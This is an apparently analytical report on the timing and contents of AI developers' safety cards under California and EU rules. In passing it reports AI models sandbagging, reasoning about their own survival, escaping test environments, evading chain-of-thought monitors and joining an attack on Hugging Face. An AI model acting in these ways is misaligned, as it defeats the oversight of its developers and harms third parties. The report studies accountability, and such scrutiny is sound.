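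Google DeepMind, however, described the February release by saying it had "upgraded our specialized reasoning mode", which suggests a new way of running Gemini 3 and not a new model. Google had published a card and a framework report for Gemini 3 Pro in November. If the upgrade only changed an existing product, those documents could have covered it until the next full release.

That defence has two weaknesses. First, Google had treated the earlier Deep Think as different enough to need its own card, citing "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already evaluated. Second, Google says it assesses a later version again when it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and the February results show a considerable change. On a set of machine-learning research tasks scored relative to human performance, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode scored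 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also almost always solved three tests of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, that no earlier model had solved consistently.

The evidence supports the Midas Project's account of how long the delay lasted. If the two products shared a model, as Google's remark about core intelligence implies, subscribers waited seven days for the relevant results. Only Google can confirm that the 12 February version was the same as the one it tested. The new results crossed no critical level, so the delay didn't hide a dangerous finding, but nobody outside Google could have known that during those seven days.

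The card's link to one of the test pages contains a tracking code that records a browsing session at 16:17 UTC on 19 February, the day this version of the card came out. Google was therefore still editing it that day. Google may have finished the tests earlier, since it dates the results only to "February 2026".

Google may also have missed a deadline under California's law, which had been in force for six weeks, but this is less certain. If the upgrade was a modification and not a new model, the answer depends partly on how Google itself defines a substantial change.

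With the same launch, Google moved away from its preview argument. According to TechInformed (2026), Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as a "public preview" from 19 February. Google published a card with framework results that same day, whereas in April 2025 it had published a shorter card, without those results, three weeks into a preview. As before, Google used one detailed report for several models in the family, and it referred readers of the new card to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail on its evaluations and safeguards.

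### Did Gemini 3.5 Flash launch without a card?

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, a faster and cheaper model, at its developer conference on 19 May 2026. It was generally available from the start, rather than released first as a preview. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026), a newsletter written around the launch, reported that Google had published no safety card for the model and had not committed to a date for one. But Google's table dates the card to 19 May, the day of the release.

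The newsletter is probably wrong, or at least was out of date by the end of the day. Its author also complained that Google had not disclosed "Preparedness Framework classifications", but that framework is OpenAI's, so the author may not have known which Google documents to look for. The author may also have written before Google posted the card that day, in which case the card still counts as a same-day document.

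Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) gives only "May 2026" as its publication date, but one of its links has the same kind of tracking code as the February card, with a session time on 15 May. Someone was therefore probably working on the document four days before the launch, rather than writing it afterwards in response to criticism. A stored copy shows that the card was public by 22 May, so even if Google's table were wrong, the delay could be no more than three days.

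The card's short framework assessment relies mostly on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, with some additional cybersecurity tests. The lack of a full set of new results may also help explain the newsletter's complaint.

### The Gemini 4 models

Google published much more for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Google's table dates the model card to 13 October. On the same day, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a blog post about the model's safety and security. A copy of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also dates from that day. The report runs to at least 90 pages and covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, the risk of losing control of the model and the safeguards against misuse.

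Argon's launch date is slightly less certain than the dates of its documents. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a software directory entry, puts Argon's announcement two weeks before 28 October, which fits a launch within a day or so of 13 October. The documents were therefore on time or very nearly so.

The Argon report also departed from Google's practice of publishing one detailed report per model family. In July 2026, Google's frontier safety page listed a separate report only for Gemini 3 Pro, although Google had released several newer models by then. The Argon report's title resembles the term "Model Report" in the EU's Code of Practice, but the resemblance doesn't show whether the AI Office received the same text, or when.

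Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in two stages. On 28 October, it announced the model as its strongest, with particular strength in cybersecurity (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). At first, only cyber defenders could use it (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). According to TrustList, Google planned to widen access gradually through Fairwind, its programme for trusted partners, and Carbon was in the US government's voluntary scheme for testing models before release. On 10 November, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

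Gemini 4 Neon followed eight days later. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) counts it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

A copy of Google's table labelled 23 November lists neither Carbon nor Neon, but this is weak evidence that Google had returned to releasing models without cards. The newest entry is from 5 November, before either model reached the general public, so the text may be older than its label. Google also publishes safety documents elsewhere, as it did with the Argon report, and it could have linked new cards from its launch posts before updating the table. As of early December 2026, no date has been confirmed for a safety document about either model, but there is also no good evidence that Google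 failed to publish one.

Whether a card for Carbon counts as late depends on the starting date. A card published on 10 November would have no delay counted from public access, but it would be 13 days late counted from the announcement of access for cyber defenders. California may have required a report when the defenders first got the model, because they use it to find and repair flaws in their own software, which probably doesn't count as developing or evaluating Carbon.

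Neon scored only one point higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. Under its stated practice, Google could decide that such a small gain didn't require another full risk assessment. That would explain a short document, as with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not a late one. Archived copies of the two launch posts, with their links intact, would be the best evidence of whether the documents were ready at launch. A newer copy of Google's table would help only if its dates matched the launches.

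## OpenAI: system card dates and the dispute over what an on-time card must contain

In early 2025, OpenAI published one system card three weeks late and released another model without any card. Since August 2025, its cards have come out on or before launch day whenever both dates are known, though several dates from 2026 are unconfirmed. Critics now focus on what the cards contain. The Midas Project, the watchdog that complained about Gemini 3 Deep Think, accused OpenAI in February and September 2026 of breaking California's law. At least one of the cards at issue was published on launch day, and none is known to have been late.

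### Deep Research and GPT-4.1

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with sources. OpenAI opened it to subscribers of its most expensive plan on 2 February 2025. It published the system card on 25 February, when it extended the feature to cheaper plans. The card was on time for the wider release but came 23 days after the first subscribers got access. Google's delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro was one day shorter and came about in a similar way.

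OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. It released the model to software developers on 14 April 2025 and said that no separate safety report was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This argument has some merit, because OpenAI released a stronger model, o3, with a card two days later, and a model weaker than one already tested is less likely to bring new dangerous abilities. But a system card also covers more ordinary things, such as how often a model gives answers that break the developer's rules, which can't be learned from another model's results. OpenAI also decided for itself whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model, since no outside definition applied to the company at the time.

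California's law now provides one, but it is unclear whether it would cover GPT-4.1, because OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train the model.

Deep Research and GPT-4.1 were exceptions for OpenAI at the time. It published system cards on launch day for GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025), o3 (16 April) and ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf (17 July). Deep Research was a feature built on a version of o3, and OpenAI ranked GPT-4.1 below its best models. OpenAI seems to have been reliable about publishing cards for its flagship launches and less careful with other releases.

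### Releases since August 2025

The table sets the main releases against their cards. As in Google's case, access for paying subscribers counts as public.

| Model | Public access | First system card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No card |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
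| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.4 | First half of 2026 | Not established | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | First half of 2026 | Not established | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 preview | June 2026 | By 14 September 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | By 14 September 2026 | Unknown |
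| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Probably 3 September 2026 | Probably none |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By mid-November 2026 | Not established | Unknown |

OpenAI's dates are easier to use than Google's because its deployment safety site labels them "Published" rather than "Updated". The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), for example, is dated 18 November, one day before the launch. These dates still come from the developer, but for some models there is also outside evidence. Fortune reported on 10 February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex had come out the week before, and it discussed the contents of the card. Even if the card's date of 5 February were wrong, the delay could be no more than five days.

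The GPT-5.3-Codex card also preceded part of the launch, since OpenAI described API access in it as still to come. Google, by contrast, had waited until the last stage of the Gemini 2.5 launch to publish its detailed report.

The evidence for when OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's system card is indirect but fairly good. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, recorded that OpenAI published a safety overview of the model on 3 September 2026. The overview and the system card share a passage word for word, so OpenAI probably prepared them together. Fortune's article of 14 September placed the launch in the previous week, but it linked to the magazine's own launch report of 3 September. If the public got the model a few days after the announcement, the card came out before the model was available.

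OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, releasing a preview in June and the full version in July. Its site has a separate card for each stage, and the preview card has a change log, so readers can distinguish the original text from later edits. If OpenAI published the preview card in June, selected users had it from the start and the wider public had it before they could use the model. The exact dates of both cards are unconfirmed, as are those for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had a card, which ConductAtlas recorded as covering safeguards for API use.

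OpenAI now publishes documents for much smaller releases than GPT-4.1. In a copy of its site labelled 24 November 2026, OpenAI lists a card for GPT-6 Cyber, an addendum for the variant GPT-Rosalind-6, an update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The results for GPT-6.1 Terra are in an addendum to the Astra card. GPT-4.1 is therefore still the clearest case of an OpenAI model without a card.

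The same list has no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the model was already public. As with Google's table, this is only weak evidence of a missing card, and OpenAI might have put the results in an update to an existing card.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex, built for long programming tasks, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity ability under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, a model removes a bottleneck to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model completed 80 percent of the scenarios in a simulated-network test, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but it applied the rating because it could not rule that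 out.

Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop the model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so such a release could violate the law.

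The card contains some of the best evidence for the complaint. OpenAI had been monitoring its coding models inside the company for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring fell short of what a formal report on safeguards for internal use would need.

OpenAI defended itself in a note in the same card, writing that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests, and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

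OpenAI admitted in the card that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on stand-ins such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks on a computer's command line. OpenAI assumed the more dangerous answer on cyberattacks because it couldn't rule that answer out, but it treated a lack of evidence about autonomy as a reason not to require the safeguards.

Outside testers' results in the card are mixed. The security company Irregular gave the model multi-stage attack scenarios and it solved none of them, which supports OpenAI's position. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult security problems after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was better at sabotage than any it had tested before, though it rarely acted covertly. Apollo also documented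 cases in which the model underperformed on purpose and reasoned about "optimizing for survival".

The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the framework and did not find it ambiguous. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same view. None of these parties, including OpenAI, is a neutral judge of a legal text, and the law sets up no body to settle such a question before a release.

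The card was still on time, and publishing it on launch day was useful because the Midas Project could find the problem and make it public within five days. But OpenAI's note explaining its reading of the framework came too late. OpenAI published it on the day it released the model, so nobody could challenge that reading before the decision took effect. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release, and this seems right even if OpenAI's account of what it meant is true.

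The question returned in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale use inside the company. Misalignment means behaviour that works against the developer's intentions. The escape shows that the risk was real, but not that GPT-5.3-Codex had needed the safeguards in February. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an outside review of the Astra card, reported that by September OpenAI was monitoring broadly for misalignment, including inside the company.

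### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI designates the new document as its framework under California's law. It also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires.

The new framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as influence operations; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI has defined tiers from 1 to 3 for every risk except manipulation, which has none yet. Higher tiers are for more dangerous abilities.

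In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not mention the tiers. OpenAI had made the promise in its framework, which it published before releasing any of the three models. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that the law lets companies choose their own rules and then only requires them to follow those rules.

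OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer framework explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed all three models under the Preparedness Framework and rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

That reply works quite well for cyberattacks. The definition of tier 2 repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of High almost word for word, and tier 3 describes a model that can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. A reader who knows that OpenAI rated Astra Critical can be fairly sure of its tier. The Preparedness Framework also covers biological and chemical weapons, the part of the weapons category that OpenAI focuses on most. The cards are harder to check against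 the framework without labels for these risks, but the omission probably hides little.

Manipulation is a weak part of the complaint. OpenAI had never defined a tier for it, so it could not have assigned one. The company wrote in its framework that it was still developing a way to assess the risk, and it considered monitoring after release more useful than testing beforehand. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't list manipulation, though the EU's Code of Practice covers it.

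The complaint is strongest on loss of control. The Preparedness Framework's category for AI self-improvement overlaps with part of this risk, but according to the Midas Project, the framework includes no assessment of loss of control itself. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's escape from its developer's control, so OpenAI had to summarise any assessment of that risk it had made under its framework.

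A model reaches tier 2 for loss of control if it can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). In the Astra card, OpenAI reported that Astra-class models could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where it had told them to try. It also found that Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

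These findings could support tier 2, or a judgement that the model fell just short of it because it evaded the monitors only in some tests. They are less likely to support tier 1, which describes models that deceive only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. OpenAI published the evidence but not the tier, so outsiders have to guess what the company concluded about the risk that worried them most that summer.

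### Did OpenAI promise to publish the tiers?

In its framework, OpenAI undertakes to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". Fortune overstated this when it described the framework as a commitment to give each new model a tier in every category. Fortune also reported that each tier comes with its own safeguards, but the framework doesn't list safeguards by tier. OpenAI undertakes only in general terms to match safeguards to a model's abilities and the way it releases the model, so the lack of a tier doesn't show that a safeguard is missing.

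The framework's commitments on reporting are firmer. OpenAI commits to recording the results of its risk assessments in a Model Report, which it treats as the same as California's transparency report. It also says it will publish details in system cards or elsewhere "when a model launches". That ties publication to the launch date, but the details need not include the tier itself.

OpenAI's position then depends on whether it assigned the tiers privately, which outsiders don't know. If it did, and recorded them in the Model Reports for the EU's AI Office, the AI Office would have what the Code of Practice calls for. But California requires large developers to publish a summary of the results, and the tier is arguably the main result. If OpenAI withheld the tier for security reasons, it would have had to justify the redaction.

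If OpenAI assigned no tiers, its defence has to be that assigning them was not appropriate or practicable. That is plausible for loss of control, since the measurements are new and OpenAI had warned that the tiers might change a great deal. It is harder to believe for cyberattacks, where OpenAI had already made nearly the same judgement under its other framework. In either case, OpenAI could have explained the choice in one sentence of the card. In its reply to Fortune, OpenAI didn't say whether it had assigned tiers.

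The vague wording may protect OpenAI in court, but it also makes the framework less useful to readers. If a developer can skip any assessment it considers impracticable without saying so, nobody outside the company can tell whether it forgot an assessment or chose to skip it.

### The state's lawsuit

No authority is known to have ruled on either complaint. In February, the Attorney General's office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the case concerns security incidents (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

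The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centres on a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

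The suit overlaps with the Midas Project's complaints in one respect. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. If a court agreed, the February allegation would look more credible, because it also concerned weak protection inside the company. But a ruling on the Hugging Face attack would not decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards or whether a system card must state a tier. An earlier system card could not have warned Hugging Face either, because the models involved had not been released.

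### On time, late or missing?

If the Midas Project is right that the Astra card lacks a loss-of-control assessment OpenAI had to publish, one could call the whole card late until OpenAI completes it. The legal reason is that a report without the required contents doesn't satisfy California's law, whatever its date. Treating such a card as late would also stop developers from getting credit for a thin document rushed out on launch day.

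But it would make a simple date depend on a legal argument that no court has settled. The Astra card would count as on time under OpenAI's reading of its framework and as still outstanding under the Midas Project's. It would also group GPT-6 Astra with GPT-4.1, although users of Astra had extensive test results from the start and users of GPT-4.1 had no card at all.

Checking only the date is no better, because a developer could then publish the easy parts of a card on time and leave out the awkward ones.

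Dating the card and the disputed assessment separately makes more sense. The Astra card was probably published on launch day, so its documentation delay is zero, but the loss-of-control tier is missing. If OpenAI had added that tier on 1 December 2026, it would have been 89 days late by the Midas Project's reading, while the card would still have been on time. OpenAI's change logs would make such an addition easy to date.

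The same method works for Google's record on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In both cases, important findings appeared well after the first card, so a single date for each model would have hidden the longer delay.

Separate dates are fair only if the missing item was due, meaning that the law required it or the developer had promised it for release day. A card isn't incomplete just because a critic can think of another test the developer should have run. By that standard, the manipulation tier was never due, and the cyber tier is missing mainly in form. The loss-of-control tier is a closer case because of the words "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt by updating the Astra card with the tier or a short explanation of why it assigned none.

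## Anthropic: system card dates before and after the laws

Anthropic was already publishing system cards for its Claude models on release day in early 2025, when Google and OpenAI sometimes were not. None of its cards since then is known to have been late, though exact dates are missing for several of its 2026 models. In December 2026, it disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less computing power than California's threshold, so state law may not have required many of the cards.

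### Releases and their cards

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a system card on 24 February 2025. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro 29 days later without one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May, also with a same-day system card. Both Anthropic launches came before the EU duties began to apply.

| Model | Public access | First system card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
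| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 February 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025, as an addendum | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | By 6 February 2026 | 1 day at most |
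| Claude Mythos Preview | None, selected partners only | 7 April 2026 | Not applicable |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 16 April 2026 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | Not established | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Not established | Unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Probably none |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Probably none |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Not established | Unknown |
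| Claude Opus 5.5 | By mid-November 2026 | Not established | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Not established | Unknown |

The evidence is best for Opus 4.5. The blog post *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) directed readers to the 150-page card on launch day. The first entry in the card's changelog, dated the same day, describes corrections to a "previous version", so Anthropic had published the card and replaced it within a day. One substantial correction concerned training data from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. The first version listed only the benchmark's public training set, but Anthropic had used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets.

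The cover of the Opus 4.6 system card gives only "February 2026", but the first changelog entry is dated 6 February, the day after the launch. Anthropic had already published a version without a changelog, so the card was public by 6 February and probably from launch day. For Opus 4.7, All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Anthropic published the 232-page card when the model became generally available.

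By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was printing a full date on the cover of its system cards. The Sonnet 5 card is dated 30 June, and the Opus 5 card is dated 24 July. Free Systems lists the two models as June and July releases, so each card may have been published the same day as its model, but either model could have come out earlier in its month.

For other models, only the release date is known. *Week of 2026-05-30* (2026), a personal news digest, reports that Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May. A later issue, *Week of 2026-06-14* (2026), dates the release of Fable 5 to 9 June. Days later, the US government made Anthropic withdraw the model, but the public already had access, so any delay in publishing its system card still counts from 9 June. Free Systems, which works from developers' own cards, also covers Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so cards for all three evidently exist, but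 their publication dates are uncertain.

Nobody is known to have complained that any of these cards was late. That is some reassurance, since the Midas Project was quick to complain about Google and OpenAI. When Gallagher set out the group's complaints against four developers in spring 2026, the section on Anthropic was about the contents of its policies rather than a missing card.

### What an early habit can show

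Anthropic was already publishing system cards before the EU and California laws took effect, so the laws cannot have caused the practice. Anticipation of the laws does not explain it either. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but the Act has never required a public system card, and California's governor signed SB 53 seven months after the 3.7 Sonnet card was published.

This makes Anthropic a useful comparison. Counting every same-day card published after August 2025 as an effect of regulation would include Anthropic's and so overstate the laws' effect. Evidence that the laws changed timing has to come from developers that used to publish late.

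In the spring of 2025, Anthropic was competing with Google and OpenAI and still had long system cards ready at launch, so a company under commercial pressure could publish a card on release day. This may have been easier for Anthropic, which had fewer products to document than Google.

It is harder to tell whether the laws have since kept the habit from lapsing. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) argues that the law ensures developers can't quietly abandon such commitments "once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies". The pressure did grow. Anthropic released six of the models in the table in the 108 days between 7 April and 24 July 2026, whereas its six launches of 2025, including the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, were spread over nine months. The cards with known dates were not delayed during those 108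 days, as one would expect if the law were sustaining the practice, but also if Anthropic had simply carried on as before.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before the governor signed it. A release-day rule would require little change from Anthropic, which already published on release day, and would also apply to its rivals. Its support is therefore weak evidence that every developer could easily meet the rule.

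### Two safety policies

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to set out how it would comply. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It sorts models' abilities into tiers and describes how Anthropic reduces the risks, protects its models from theft and responds to safety incidents.

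Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, in use since 2023, alongside the new framework. It designates the new framework for SB 53 and other regulation, and the older policy remains voluntary. California requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so the choice of document determines which promises the Attorney General can enforce.

Gallagher argues that Anthropic put the weaker text forward for enforcement. She describes the compliance framework as "significantly thinner", with risk tiers but no binding safeguards, while the detailed commitments are in the policy that no authority can enforce. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

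Anthropic's explanation is that the voluntary policy should express what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. This has some merit, because if every ambitious promise became enforceable, the company's lawyers would have good reason to weaken them. A separate document lets the voluntary policy stay demanding.

But nothing then obliges Anthropic to keep its safety policy demanding. In February 2026 the company released version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its central commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Still, a developer under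 that pressure might publish a system card on time but understate the model's dangerous abilities.

Gallagher is right about what can be enforced, but designating the older policy might not have saved the pause commitment. California lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could have dropped the commitment legally. Until it did, the state could have held the company to it.

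The card's legal deadline comes directly from SB 53, not from either policy. The compliance framework still affects timing, because Anthropic has to define in it when a modified model needs a new report. That definition is important because Anthropic moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months. A less demanding framework can also mean fewer risk assessments to summarise by release day.

### The Risk Report's separate schedule

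Each system card covers a particular model release. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy added the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In it, the company argues that the overall risk from its models is acceptable, given its safeguards. Risk Reports are not tied to launch dates, so one that appears six weeks after a launch is not six weeks late.

The system card and the Risk Report are connected, however, because the card's tests alone can't support some of its conclusions. Results on coding tasks, refusals of harmful requests or deceptive behaviour come from testing the new model. An estimate of the overall risk from misalignment also depends on how Anthropic uses its models internally, how closely it monitors them and what would happen if they tried to cause harm. The argument about those matters is in the Risk Report, and the card mostly updates it.

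Anthropic began the risk summary in its Opus 5 system card by noting that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It then reported that Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties". That finding rests on new tests of Opus 5, but the conclusion about the model's risk also depends on the Fable 5 assessment being right. If Anthropic revised that assessment, it would need to reconsider its conclusion about Opus 5 even if every test result in the card still held.

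The Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 is the closest thing to a late Anthropic document. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic had made a commitment about future frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, apparently to write a sabotage risk report for each. It released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, published the report on 10 February, and then added links to it in the Opus 4.6 card. Customers therefore had the card for five days before they could read the fuller argument about sabotage.

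The five days between the launch and the sabotage report count as a delay only if Anthropic had promised the report for release day, and no such deadline is known. Its date can still fairly be compared with the launch because, unlike a periodic Risk Report, it covered one particular model. The system card was at most a day late and probably on time.

### Did California require the cards?

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay on how developers might agree to slow AI progress. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. Some of these models set new performance records. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms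 and argued that computing power was no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

California uses the same number as its threshold for a frontier model, and it requires transparency reports only for models above it. If Kaplan's figures match the way California counts, the state did not require a release-day report for most of the year's Claude models. Many of them probably exceeded the EU's lower threshold of 10^25, but the EU documents go to the AI Office. Anthropic would then have published most of its 2026 cards without a legal duty to do so.

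Before the laws took effect, Anthropic had already told the business professor Ethan Mollick, after the 3.7 Sonnet launch, that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A FLOP is one computing operation. The company expected future models to be much bigger, but nearly two years later most were still below 10^26 FLOP.

According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has clarified that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. California's total also includes later training, so a figure for the initial run alone would prove little.

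It is less certain how Anthropic counted training computation for models built on earlier ones. Suppose a base model takes 6 × 10^25 operations and each of three successive versions adds 1.5 × 10^25 to the one before. The third version's total is 7.5 × 10^25 if only the base and that version's own round of training are counted. California's cumulative count gives 1.05 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. Kaplan wrote that many models used "considerably less" than 10^26, so the counting method probably matters for only a few of them.

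Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded California's threshold, and probably Opus 5.5 as well, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fell below it. If he is right, California didn't require the system cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the best-documented same-day cards of 2026. It probably did require the Fable cards, but their dates are still unconfirmed.

Anthropic may have treated the law as covering all its cards anyway. Following one routine for every launch is simpler than making a legal decision each time, and it protects the company if a count near the threshold turns out to be wrong. If so, SB 53 could have influenced even the cards it didn't require.

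Outsiders could not have worked any of this out during the year. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold, and he lowered the estimate only after Kaplan's disclosure. California's Department of Technology could usefully consider his mistake in its first review of the definition, which is due within weeks.

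## xAI: Grok model cards since July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety document and probably took six weeks to publish one. It has since published cards for several newer models, and the one for Grok 4.6 probably came out on launch day in August 2026. But a month earlier, with California's law in force, the card for Grok 4.5 was five or six days late. The company has also changed its name twice. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and Real Python's *Grok* now lists it as SpaceX Super Intelligence.

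### Grok 4

The day after Grok 4 launched, Willison (2025), a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, complained that it "isn't even accompanied by a model card". A week later there was still no card, and Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had not answered questions about whether one existed or would follow. xAI had also released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety tests.

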